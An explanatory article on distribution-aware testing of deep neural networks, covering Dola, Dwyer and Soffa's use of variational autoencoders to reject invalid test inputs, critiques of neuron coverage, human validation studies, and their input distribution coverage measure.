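# Matthew B. Dwyer, Swaroopa Dola and Mary Lou Soffa on distribution-aware testing of deep neural networks

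## Why does it matter whether a test input is valid?

In distribution-aware testing of deep neural networks, the tester counts only inputs that resemble the data a network learned from. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Researchers have built such programs to steer cars and small drones, where a wrong answer can do harm. Since about 2017, software engineers have written test generators for them, which are programs that produce new inputs meant to make a network give a wrong answer. Many of these inputs look nothing like what the network was built to handle, and it is unclear what a failure on such an input proves.

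Swaroopa Dola worked on this problem as a doctoral student in computer engineering at the University of Virginia, together with advisors Matthew B. Dwyer and Mary Lou Soffa, both professors of computer science there. Dwyer's earlier work was in program analysis and formal specification. According to ETAPS's *Matthew B. Dwyer*, a speaker's biography from a European group of software conferences, he is Robert Thomson Distinguished Professor and an Amazon Scholar. Soffa had worked on compilers and software testing, and presented the argument in a keynote at SPLASH (2020), a conference on programming and software, six months before the team's first paper appeared. Dola's doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (2023), added a measure of how much of the data a test set covers and a generator of varied and rare tests.

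### What testing a neural network involves

Testing a program means running it on an input and comparing its answer with the right one. The rule that decides whether the answer is wrong is the test oracle. For ordinary software, a written specification often supplies the oracle. A network that reads handwritten digits has no written specification, only images that people have labelled, and nobody has labelled the new images that a generator makes.

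Some tools look for faults without knowing the right answer for each test input. DeepXplore, a test generator that Pei and colleagues published in 2017, runs several networks trained on the same data and treats a disagreement among them as a fault. DLFuzz, a later tool, needs only one network. It slightly alters an existing image and checks whether the network's answer changes. Both methods assume that the new image still has a right answer. If the alterations have turned a 7 into a smudge, two networks can disagree about it without either being at fault.

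A tester also has to decide when to stop. Programmers base this decision on coverage, the share of a program that the tests have exercised. In ordinary code, they can count the statements that ran. That count is useless for a neural network because every input passes through every layer, so a single test would run everything. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. A neuron is a unit that applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.

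Suppose a network has ten neurons and the tester counts a neuron as covered once its output exceeds a threshold of 0.25. An image of a 3 pushes neurons 1, 2, 4 and 7 above the threshold, so coverage is 40%. An image of an 8 does the same for neurons 2, 4, 7 and 9, and coverage rises to 50% because only neuron 9 is new. A second 3 that activates the same neurons as the first leaves coverage unchanged. The generator then produces an image of random blots that happens to activate neurons 5 and 6, and coverage rises to 70%, even though the tester has learned nothing more about how the network classifies digits.

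### Programs check their input and networks do not

A program that calculates age from a date of birth might first check that the date exists. Given the 31st of February, it would return an error message without running the code that computes ages. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) start from the general case, in which a specification S assigns every possible input either a right answer or an error value e. Inputs with a right answer form the set V of valid inputs, and the rest are invalid. A well-built program has the same division in its code, with a check, a branch that processes valid inputs, and a branch that handles errors.

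In a program that checks its input, an invalid test is useful. Entering the 31st of February, for example, runs the check and the error branch, and adds coverage only for those lines. So programmers can usually trust the intuition that more coverage is better.

A digit-reading network has no separate branches for handling invalid input. Its output has ten possible values and no error value, so it classifies a photograph of a shoe as a digit. The photograph also passes through the same layers as a real digit and activates many of the same neurons. A network could be trained to recognise invalid input, as Dola and colleagues concede, but nothing in its structure would confine that task to a separate set of neurons.

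What, then, should a tester demand of a network N? The team's condition is

Pr( N(i) = S(i) | i ∈ V ) ≥ 1 − ε

Given that an input i is valid, the network should agree with the specification with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate the developers will tolerate. The condition does not apply to invalid inputs (those outside V), so a wrong answer on one cannot violate it.

A single failure on a valid input does not breach the condition either. LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network in the team's experiments, misclassifies 1.34% of the standard test images, or about 134 in 10,000, and a developer who set ε at 2% would have to accept those errors. Failing tests still show where a network is weak, but they do not by themselves give the error rate that the condition limits. The condition also depends on V, which has an exact boundary for the date program but for a network stands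 for the input distribution, the population of inputs from which the training data come and on which the network is meant to work. Inputs become improbable gradually, so somebody has to decide how improbable an input may be before it counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). The team leaves that decision to a learned model and a threshold, and calls an input "valid" if the model accepts it. Other researchers ask people instead, and the two verdicts may differ.

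### What invalid tests cost

Most obviously, generating invalid images wastes computing time, because testers learn little from them about how the network performs its actual task. In the team's 2021 experiments, an average of 42% of generated tests were invalid.

Invalid inputs also waste developers' time, because somebody has to look at each failing test and work out what went wrong. If a large share of the failures come from images that are just blots and smears, Dola and colleagues fear that developers will stop using the tools. This is a reasonable guess, but they offer no study of developers to support it.

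The damage to coverage is less obvious but more serious for the team's purposes, because many generators use neuron coverage to guide their search. To illustrate it, the researchers took the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid tests from each of two generators and recorded which of LeNet-1's 52 neurons each group activated.

| Generator | Valid tests alone | Invalid tests alone | Both together |
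|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 0.462 (24 neurons) | 0.442 (23) | 0.462 (24) |
| DeepXplore | 0.692 (36) | 0.673 (35) | 0.808 (42) |

With DLFuzz, the invalid tests activated 23 neurons, all among the 24 that the valid tests activated, so someone who saw only the coverage scores could not tell which group was valid. With DeepXplore, the two groups shared 29 neurons, and the invalid tests activated six that no valid test did. Adding the invalid tests raised coverage from 0.692 to 0.808. A tester who trusted the score would prefer the larger set, even though the increase came entirely from invalid tests.

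The comparison is imperfect because the combined DeepXplore set has 200 tests and the valid set has 100, and extra tests of any kind tend to raise coverage. A stricter comparison would add 100 more valid tests and check how many of the six neurons they covered. The scores still establish the narrower point that invalid inputs count toward neuron coverage just as valid ones do.

### Whose job is the invalid input?

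One could object that a network's behaviour on inputs outside V also matters, because a deployed network will receive such inputs, for example when a camera gets dirty or a user uploads the wrong file.

Dwyer (2021), in *Distribution-aware Validation and Verification of Neural Networks*, answers this question with an idea from software engineering. A precondition is a requirement that an input must meet before a function is called. A square-root routine, for instance, may require a number that is not negative. Testers of critical software concentrate on inputs that satisfy the precondition, and the surrounding system has to handle violations as errors while it runs. Dwyer describes the data distribution as an "implicit precondition" on the use of a network, and proposes that testers concentrate on inputs from that distribution and leave the surrounding system to handle the others.

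The 2021 paper ends by sketching how that might look. An OOD detector would sit in front of a "defensive" network, passing familiar inputs on to it and returning an error for the rest, which restores the branch that the date program had. Testers would then test the network only on valid inputs and the detector on a much wider range, and higher coverage of both parts would again be a good sign.

This answers the objection only where such a detector exists. The team observes that networks seldom separate valid from invalid input in practice, and proposes the defensive design as later work. If a network runs without a detector, somebody will eventually experience its confident misreading of a shoe, and a test suite without shoes will not reveal that failure. The team's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what a test measures. Valid inputs test how well the network does its task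 and invalid inputs test whether the system can recognise what lies outside that task, so a single score that mixes them measures neither ability well.

In the abstract of a keynote at an AI safety workshop (SafeAI, *Speakers*, 2022), Dwyer argues from the same premise that testers should also judge their efforts by how well they cover the data distribution. Rejecting invalid tests would not be enough, since a thousand near-identical 3s can all be valid yet cover little of the distribution. In *Leveraging Latent-space Generative Models for Testing* (2025), Dwyer shifts the emphasis to producing tests. He says a model used for this should supply realistic and diverse inputs and let testers target chosen regions of the input space.

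### How a variational autoencoder judges an input

Distribution-aware testing requires a way to tell whether an input belongs to the distribution, which nobody can write down. An image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is a 28-by-28 grid of pixels, and almost every way of filling in those 784 values gives visual noise. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) invoke the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways, such as slant, thickness and size. If a model could learn that surface from the training data, testers could check how close a new image is to it.

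For this, the team uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which grew out of the plain autoencoder. A plain autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an input x into a few numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds an approximation of x from them. The space of those numbers is called the latent space. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt input is close to the original, but it does not control where in the latent space the encoder places inputs. The encoded inputs may therefore sit in scattered clumps, and a point between two clumps may not decode to anything sensible.

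A VAE removes much of that freedom. For each latent dimension its encoder gives a mean and a spread, which together describe a small bell curve, where a plain encoder would give one number. The VAE draws a code z at random from these curves. The decoder turns z into another set of bell curves, this time over the pixels of the input. Before any image arrives, the assumption about z (the "prior") is that each dimension follows a standard Normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over the training inputs:

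E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original input x given only its code z, so the first term grows as reconstruction improves. In the second term, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for x, p(z) is the standard Normal prior, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Subtracting it penalises the encoder when its distribution differs from the prior.

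These aims conflict. Images are easiest to reconstruct when each one's code is far from all the others, but the penalty vanishes only when every image receives the same distribution of codes, which would then carry no information about the image. Training produces a compromise in which the codes cluster around the origin and similar images have nearby codes, so a small step in the latent space changes the decoded image only slightly.

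Dola and colleagues show this with dSprites, an artificial dataset of 64-by-64-pixel images of simple shapes. Their VAE compresses each image's 4,096 pixels to six numbers. Five of these each control one feature of the shape: its horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation or type. Changing the sixth has no visible effect, because the images contain no further variation for the model to record. The makers of dSprites generated it from exactly five features, but for most data nobody knows how many features there are or whether people would have names for them.

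To judge a new input, the 2021 work uses the VAE's reconstruction probability, a score that An and Cho proposed in 2015. The encoder turns the input into a distribution of codes, the VAE samples one of them, and the decoder turns that code into bell curves over the pixels. The score is the probability of the original input under those curves. A handwritten 4 scores high because training has fitted both networks to such images. A shoe also receives a code, but the decoder has learned to produce only digits, so its output matches the shoe poorly and the score is low. An input that scores below a fixed threshold counts as invalid.

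The score stands in for the probability of the input but leaves out how likely the code is. An odd image will pass if the decoder rebuilds it well. Worse, models of this family sometimes rank whole datasets wrongly. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, can give higher scores to pictures of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Dola and colleagues knew of the problem and chose to train their models on MNIST and SVHN, where earlier research had not found it.

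## Do test generators produce invalid inputs, and does neuron coverage reward them?

Dola and colleagues counted the invalid tests by running three published generators on eight image classifiers and scoring every resulting test with a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. Two of the generators, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, alter existing images to try to provoke wrong answers and raise neuron coverage. The third, DeepConcolic, adapts a technique from program testing. It runs the network on a concrete image, then solves for an altered image that would activate a neuron not yet covered.

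Four of the networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST and four classify house numbers from SVHN. They range from LeNet-1, with 52 neurons, to VGG19, with 28,884. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 randomly chosen images per dataset. DeepConcolic started from a single image, as in its makers' experiments, which had a 12-hour limit.

### Setting the cut-off

To choose the cut-off for the reconstruction probability, the team needed examples of invalid inputs. They took these from other datasets with the same image size and unrelated subjects. For the digits they used FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and for the house numbers they used the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They then tried a range of cut-offs and kept the one with the highest F-measure:

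F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of rejected inputs that come from the foreign dataset, and R is the share of foreign inputs that the VAE rejects. F approaches 1 only when both are high. The best cut-offs gave an F of 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN. False alarms, meaning genuine digits or house numbers that the VAE rejected, came to 0.3% for MNIST and 2.4% for SVHN. Misses, meaning foreign inputs that it accepted, came to 1.42% and 6.19%.

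The VAE can tell digits from clothing, but the generators produce altered digits. They take a 4, for example, and add noise to it or cover part of it. Comparing digits with clothing doesn't show how much noise should make a 4 invalid. Two cut-offs that separate digits from clothing equally well may divide slightly altered digits quite differently.

### What the models rejected

The VAE rejected 42% of tests on average, but the rate varied widely with the tool and its settings. DeepXplore can alter an image by covering part of it with a patch, changing the brightness, or altering small squares. On the digit networks, the VAE rejected over 90% of the tests made with patches and under 1% of those made with small squares. For changes in brightness, it rejected 94% on LeNet-1, 63% on LeNet-5 and under 1% on the other two. The average therefore depends on the mix of tools and settings. DeepConcolic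 raises the average because the VAE rejected all of its tests, which were generated from very few starting images.

The team repeated the exercise with PixelCNN++, a generative model that, unlike a VAE, gives the probability of an image directly.

| Tests | Rejected by the VAE | Rejected by PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, small squares, MNIST | under 1% | none |
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 36–46% for three networks, under 1% for the fourth | all |
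| DLFuzz, SVHN | 9–20% | over 60% |
| DeepConcolic, both datasets | all | all |

The two models give similar results for DeepConcolic but very different ones for DLFuzz. On the fourth digit network, the VAE accepted more than 99% of DLFuzz's tests and PixelCNN++ accepted none. The calibration doesn't show which is right, because PixelCNN++ also reached an F-measure of 0.99 on digits against clothing. Dola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of invalid tests depends on the model. The finding that the generators make some inputs unlike the training data seems well supported, since both models rejected many, but the 42% figure is much less certain.

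### What the coverage scores reward

The team compared the coverage of accepted and rejected tests, using neuron coverage and three finer criteria that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2018. All three start by running the training data through the network and recording the lowest and highest output of each neuron n, written low(n) and up(n). With N neurons in total:

- k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's range from low(n) to up(n) into k equal bins. The score is the number of bins that at least one test hits, divided by k × N.
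- Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts the neurons that some test pushes above up(n), adds those that some test pushes below low(n), and divides by 2N.
- Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the neurons pushed above up(n), and divides by N.

Suppose a neuron's outputs on the training data run from 0 to 10, and that range is split into k = 100 bins, the value the team used. A test that produces 3.14 fills one bin. A test that produces 12 fills no bin but counts toward NBC and SNAC, and one that produces −1 counts toward NBC alone. NBC and SNAC therefore reward invalid inputs almost by definition, because a tester maximises them by finding outputs that the training data never produced, and an obvious way to do that is to feed the network inputs unlike the training data.

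Invalid tests scored at least as high as valid ones in 72% of the 96 comparisons across eight networks, three generators and four coverage criteria. Some gaps were large. With DeepXplore on LeNet-1, for example, the valid tests reached a KMNC of 11.3% and the invalid tests reached 58%.

The 72% is inflated, though, because DeepConcolic accounts for 32 of the comparisons and had no valid tests, so its invalid tests could not do worse. Without it, the team's tables show invalid tests matching or beating valid ones in 38 of 64 comparisons, or 59%. Nine of those 38 are ties, five of them at zero. Invalid tests matched or beat valid ones in 27 of 32 comparisons for DeepXplore, but in only 11 of 32 for DLFuzz.

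The groups differ in size as well. On the fourth digit network, where the VAE rejected under 1% of DLFuzz's tests, the invalid tests reached a KMNC of 1.6% against 47.5% for the valid ones, surely because there were so few invalid tests. Unequal numbers could also have inflated the coverage of invalid tests where DeepXplore produced mostly those. The tables do show that keeping invalid tests raises a tester's coverage under the finer criteria too. With DLFuzz on LeNet-1, adding the invalid tests to the valid ones raised KMNC from 49.2% to 56.4%.

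### Other evidence on neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues presented neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017) as a good measure of how comprehensively tests exercise a network. They compared it with code coverage and found that neuron coverage varied much more with the inputs. The 10,000 MNIST test images, for example, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. However, this comparison doesn't show that neuron coverage varies with the faults the inputs reveal.

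Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for that link directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took attack algorithms, which alter images slightly until a network errs, and added a term that raises coverage by evening out the neurons' activity. This gave them 2,095 test suites at many levels of coverage. They then correlated coverage with the attack's success rate, two standard scores of how natural the images look, and how evenly the network's answers spread over the classes.

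Each question produced 64 correlations. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with attack success in 2, naturalness in 1 and evenness in 3. Negative correlations were far more common, at 33, 44 and 21 respectively. The naturalness result comes closest to the Virginia team's complaint, and it does not depend on a VAE or a cut-off. The attack success result is harder to interpret because some of the fall in average success, from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its largest weight, may come from using one search for two aims. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim a lack of correlation, not causation, and do not call the measure useless.

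In a simpler experiment, reported in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) made 10,000 noisy copies of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, matching the size of the full test set. On ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the real test set added 8.5 percentage points of KMNC to what the training data had covered, while the noisy copies added 27. Making 100,000 copies raised the gain only to 28.4. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older criteria respond to the quantity of inputs and not their diversity, but here the noise seems to have mattered far more than the quantity.

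Yuan and colleagues proposed a replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC), which grows as the outputs of a layer's neurons spread out and vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a proper coverage criterion because extra tests can lower it. For example, if a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests on which it outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same tests 20 times, the lowest score was as much as 10.42% below the highest.

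Kim and colleagues also question the noisy-copies experiment. They argue that images that look like duplicates to a person may exercise a network in different ways, so a criterion that gives them a high score is not necessarily wrong. They would rather judge criteria by whether high-scoring tests catch faults, ideally real ones, though they note that no comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists yet. The Virginia team's comparison does not meet that standard either. It shows that inputs the VAE rejects count toward coverage, but it does not establish whether those inputs reveal faults.

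### What people make of the rejected images

Whether test generators produce invalid inputs depends on what "invalid" means. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They collected misclassified images from five generators, with 100 per generator for each of MNIST and SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The MNIST and SVHN tests all targeted the digit 5, and the ImageNet tests all targeted pizza.

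The researchers recruited 220 crowd workers and showed each image to two of them, who either chose a label or said that the image did not belong. They dropped images on which the two disagreed about validity. They also scored the images with two automatic validators. One was the Virginia team's method, with a newly trained VAE. The other, SelfOracle, also uses a VAE but sets its cut-off from the training data, without a foreign dataset.

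For MNIST, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations produce images with generative models, and DeepJanus edits the outline of a digit.

| Generator | Both people accepted | Of these, the VAE accepted | Both people rejected | Of these, the VAE accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 75 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| DLFuzz | 99 | 40 | 0 | – |
| Sinvad | 96 | 94 | 0 | – |
| Feature Perturbations | 93 | 85 | 1 | 1 |
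| DeepJanus | 96 | 92 | 0 | – |

The VAE rejected 138 of these images, all of which both assessors had accepted, and it accepted all 19 images that both assessors had rejected. It was therefore a worse guide to which digits people can read than accepting every image would have been.

Riccio and Tonella trace many of the false rejections to the background. MNIST digits sit on pure black, and DLFuzz and DeepXplore often turn it faintly grey. People ignore the grey, but the VAE was not trained on it and reconstructs it badly. The VAE also wrongly accepted some digits that DeepXplore's brightness changes had turned almost entirely white or black, possibly because a nearly uniform image is easy to reconstruct.

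The cut-off matters too. SelfOracle's VAE had an architecture very similar to the team's, yet it accepted all 99 of the DLFuzz images in the comparison with people. The two validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average across the three datasets, and SelfOracle did about seven points better than the team's method. On ImageNet, both validators accepted everything, including four Sinvad images that both assessors had rejected. Dola and colleagues had worked around the dependence on simple datasets by choosing MNIST and SVHN, but it was a real limit.

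The human verdicts have weaknesses too, since a worker who must choose from ten digits may name one for an image that nobody would confidently read, and a single target digit is a narrow sample. Still, the DLFuzz result is awkward for the team. Riccio and Tonella also asked whether each readable image still showed the digit it started from, and for DLFuzz on MNIST 99% did. So nearly all of the 59 tests that the VAE would have discarded exposed genuine mistakes on legible 5s. A developer whose scanner produces grey backgrounds would want to know about those mistakes, even though such images are improbable under MNIST, as the VAE estimates, and the network arguably never learned to read them.

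An accepted test can also be unsound, because the generator may have changed what the image shows. On SVHN, only 38% of the readable tests kept their original label on average, and only 9% of Sinvad's did. If a generator turns a 5 into a clear 1 and the network answers "1", the tool records a failure even though the network is right. Checking whether an image belongs to the distribution cannot catch this error.

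Later work suggests that a single VAE score is too crude for harder images. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) studied 6,493 photographs of power-grid equipment with artificial rain, fog or snow added. Two trained labellers removed the unrealistic ones, and engineers then checked that any defect in the original was still visible. Only 54.2% passed. On these images and a smaller CIFAR-10 set, a classifier that combined 13 measures of image similarity was on average 15% more accurate than a VAE score, even though the researchers had tuned the VAE's cut-off on human labels. Average accuracy reached 97% when the classifier could refer doubtful images to a person. On the power-grid images, people had to label about a fifth of the set for the classifier to reach 96%.

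Researchers now often use both automatic and manual checks. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes automatic scores and manual inspection as parallel practices, and *XMutant* (2025), which presents a newer generator, reports verdicts from SelfOracle and from human assessors. People still reject many generated tests. In a small check in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors passed only 11 of 25 generated MNIST tests. The pass rate rose to 80% when the generator stayed closer to typical images.

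### When unfamiliar inputs are part of the job

The case for discarding OOD tests depends on the assumption that the training data define which inputs the network should handle. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), however, argue in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that conditions in use usually differ from those in training, so adequate testing may need some OOD inputs.

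They trained a network on 9,000 upright MNIST digits and tested it on rotated ones. Accuracy was 99% on upright digits, 95% at 15 degrees, 75% at 30, 44% at 45 and 17% at 90. A tester who used only upright digits would have missed this decline. The failures were also partly predictable. At 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49% of the images whose simple features, such as stroke density, occurred in pairings already present in the upright data, and 18% of the images with at least one new pairing.

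Whether the drop at 30 degrees matters depends on where the network will be used. If a sorting machine receives tilted envelopes, it has to read a tilted 7, even if a VAE trained on upright digits assigns that image a low probability. Tilted digits should then be added to the training data, which changes the distribution and therefore the VAE trained on it. If every envelope arrives straight, the 75% is harmless. Someone who knows the machine has to decide which case applies, because the training images alone don't show how envelopes will arrive.

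The team's proposed "defensive" network, which puts an OOD detector in front of the classifier, would make that decision explicit. If the detector rejects a readable digit, the system refuses the user's input, and if it accepts a blank image, the classifier will label it as a digit. On Riccio and Tonella's DeepXplore images, the team's VAE would have rejected 65 of 75 readable digits and accepted all 18 unreadable ones. Testing it on pictures of clothing would not have exposed either problem. A useful test set for the detector would need many slightly altered digits close to the cut-off, with people deciding which of them the system ought to read.

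## How can one measure how much of the input distribution a test set covers?

After rejecting invalid inputs, a tester still has to measure how much of the input distribution the remaining tests cover. This requires dividing the distribution into parts and counting the parts that contain at least one test. For ordinary software, testers can usually derive the parts, such as empty, small and large files, from a specification. Nobody has listed such parts for images of digits, so researchers use the latent space of a VAE, whose dimensions represent how the training images vary.

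### The first proposal

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, were the first to define coverage this way. If one latent dimension represents the thickness of a digit's strokes, cutting its range into three sections separates thin, medium and thick strokes, and a good test set should include all three. Byun and Rayadurgam trained a VAE with eight latent dimensions on MNIST and cut each dimension into three sections of equal probability, which gives 3^8 = 6,561 combinations. Their score is the share of these that contain at least one test.

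They tried it on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwriting with 28,000 images of each digit. Images of a single digit covered between 14% and 30% of the combinations, and images of all ten digits covered 84%. Neuron coverage stayed at about 73% throughout, so it could not distinguish a set of only 1s from a set with every digit.

Dola and colleagues took up the idea and criticised four things about it:

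- Some latent dimensions carry no information, and counting them distorts the score.
- Some combinations are so improbable that no realistic test would reach them, yet they count toward the total.
- An encoder gives a code to any input whatever, so OOD inputs add coverage.
- Full combinations quickly become too numerous to cover. With the largest VAE in the team's experiments, there would be about 10^81.

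The last criticism is a little unfair, since the four-page paper worked with 6,561 combinations and had already suggested combining only a few dimensions at a time. The team's own measure, input distribution coverage (IDC), takes that approach and adds a remedy for each of the other three problems.

### How input distribution coverage works

IDC starts by removing OOD inputs. The team's 2021 work had used reconstruction probability for this, but for IDC they chose likelihood regret, a score that Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) introduced because VAEs can give some foreign images a higher probability than familiar ones. Many remedies for this problem, they found, fail on VAEs. Likelihood regret measures how much better the VAE could explain an input x if it adapted to that input alone:

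regret(x) = log p(x) after adapting − log p(x) before

The trained VAE first estimates the log-probability of x. Its encoder then trains for a fixed number of further steps on x alone, and the VAE estimates the log-probability again. The increase, called the regret, is slight for a familiar image because the encoder was already close to its best, but it can be large for an unfamiliar one. IDC discards any input whose regret exceeds a cut-off. The team again set the cut-off with foreign datasets, this time adding noise and blank images, so the earlier doubt about slightly altered digits remains.

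The encoder then represents each remaining test as a bell curve in each latent dimension, and IDC keeps only the curve's mean. IDC also drops dimensions that carry no information, which the team defines as those where the average KL divergence between the encoder's curve and the standard Normal prior is below 0.01. In these dimensions nearly every input gets the same curve, centred near zero, so tests would almost never reach the outer intervals and no test set could come close to full coverage. One of the team's VAEs for CIFAR-10 kept 11 of its 64 dimensions, and another kept 63.

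Next, the tester chooses a target density, the share of the latent distribution's probability that the tests should cover. In a standard Normal distribution with many dimensions, most of the probability lies in a shell around the origin. With 100 dimensions, for example, nearly all points are between 8 and 12 units from the origin. IDC takes the thinnest shell that holds the target density and ignores any test whose code falls outside it. Dola and colleagues suggest a density of perhaps 0.95 for a system where little is at stake and 0.99999 for a critical one.

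IDC then cuts each dimension into intervals of equal probability. With four intervals, the cuts fall at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The intervals don't have to match anything a person would name.

To count what the tests cover, the team borrows from combinatorial interaction testing, a technique for software with many settings. Ten settings with five values each allow 5^10 = 9,765,625 configurations, which is too many to run. A tester can instead ask that every combination of values of any t settings appear in at least one test. With t = 2, each pair of values has to occur somewhere, but most full configurations never do. The share of these combinations that a test set includes is its t-way coverage. IDC treats each latent dimension as a setting and each interval as a value. With k dimensions and |P| intervals in each, the number of combinations is

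C(k, t) · |P|^t

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t dimensions out of k. Five dimensions, ten intervals and t = 3 give 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 combinations. A single test covers ten of them, one for each choice of three dimensions, so full coverage takes at least 1,000 tests.

A combination fixes the intervals of t dimensions and leaves the others free. It is feasible if at least one point in the shell fits it. For example, with five dimensions and a target density of 0.9999, the shell ends 5.22 units from the origin. A point with three coordinates above 3.1 is at least 3.1 × √3 ≈ 5.37 units away, which is outside the shell, so any combination that requires three such coordinates is infeasible. IDC is the number of covered combinations divided by the number of feasible ones.

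This correction mattered less in the team's experiments than their criticism of the earlier measure suggests. Most of the experiments used t = 3 and 20 intervals, so the outermost interval starts at about 1.64. Three coordinates at that value give a distance of only 2.85 from the origin, well within the shell's outer radius, so the shell rules out no combinations. It would rule out a great many if a tester counted full combinations over dozens of dimensions.

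### An example with four tests

Dola and colleagues illustrate the procedure with dSprites, a set of artificial images of simple shapes. They start with four tests, one of which is entirely black. Its likelihood regret exceeds the cut-off of 40.3, so IDC discards it. Only five of the VAE's ten latent dimensions carry information. At a target density of 0.9999, the shell runs from 0.25 to 5.22 units from the origin, and the codes of the other three tests lie within it.

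The example has five dimensions with four intervals each and uses t = 1, so a test set only has to reach each of the 5 × 4 = 20 intervals once. Each test covers five intervals, one per dimension, but some overlap, so the three tests together cover 11. The score is 11/20, or 55%.

Nine values are missing, two in each of four dimensions and one in the fifth, so two more tests can cover them all. The team picked points in the missing intervals, filled in the five uninformative dimensions at random, and ran the two resulting codes through the decoder to produce images that raise coverage to 100%.

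### Variety against quantity

Because dSprites has known features, a tester can control exactly how varied a selection of its 737,280 images is. The team used this to compare two ways of enlarging a set. One added images with a feature value missing from the set, such as a new size. The other added about nine times as many images as the set already held, using only feature values already present.

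For instance, a test set with images of only the two smallest of six sizes had a median 3-way coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of the third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it to only 63.2%. Across three VAE designs, each trained ten times, the smaller but more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons made before coverage levelled off.

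The advantage was statistically significant for shape, size and both positions, but not for orientation (p = 0.99). The team attributes this to symmetry. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so many of the orientations labelled as new produce images that the set already contains. If so, the fault lies in the experiment's labels rather than in IDC, because the labels count rotations that don't change the image. Overall, the results are good evidence that IDC responds to variety when a VAE has learned the features cleanly, as it did for dSprites, though the same check isn't possible with photographs.

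### Sensitivity to new tests

The team next compared IDC with six white-box criteria, which need access to the network's internals. Four are neuron coverage, KMNC, NBC and SNAC. The other two are likelihood-based and distance-based surprise coverage. Both score each test by comparing the network's internal activations on it with those on the training data, then divide the range of scores into buckets and count the buckets that contain at least one score.

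The researchers started with the full test sets of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and added 1,000 generated tests at a time, using a different generation method at each step and discarding OOD inputs. IDC rose significantly more than neuron coverage, KMNC, NBC and likelihood-based surprise coverage. Its advantage over SNAC was not significant (p = 0.07), and it had none over distance-based surprise coverage (p = 0.55). IDC rose by less than 1% in 5 of 25 steps, compared with 19 for SNAC and 8 for distance-based surprise coverage.

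A larger rise in coverage is not necessarily better, though. The experiment assumes that each new batch should increase coverage, but nobody established how much variety the batches added. Yuan and colleagues' noisy copies raised KMNC more than the real test set did, which shows that coverage can rise sharply with tests of doubtful value.

### Cost and the choice of VAE

Likelihood regret took over 99% of the running time because it retrains the encoder for every input. For 10,000 MNIST tests, this step took about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while everything else took about five seconds with the fastest VAE. Switching to ODIN, a faster OOD detector, cut the total time for CIFAR-10 from about three hours to 15 minutes. Of 2,000 generated CIFAR-10 tests, ODIN accepted 1,628 and likelihood regret accepted 1,686, though not necessarily the same images. ODIN also needs a classifier trained on labelled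 data.

The coverage score depends on the VAE used to measure it. When the team measured the same random samples of test images with four VAEs per dataset, the scores differed clearly. The highest came from the VAEs that kept the most dimensions and whose codes came closest to a standard Normal distribution. Dola and colleagues recommend choosing a VAE by that closeness, which makes sense because the intervals have equal probability only if the codes follow the Normal curve. In one FashionMNIST dimension the codes did not follow it, and the first eight of 20 intervals held very few images. A tester may then be unable to reach 100% coverage, and a score of 60% does not mean the same thing under different VAEs.

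IDC has the three properties that Kim and colleagues ask of a coverage criterion: adding tests cannot lower the score, the order of the tests does not matter, and the score has a fixed maximum. IDC is also a black-box criterion, meaning it ignores the inside of the network, so the score stays the same when developers retrain or replace the network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl stress this advantage in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, since developers may change a network hundreds of times while tuning it.

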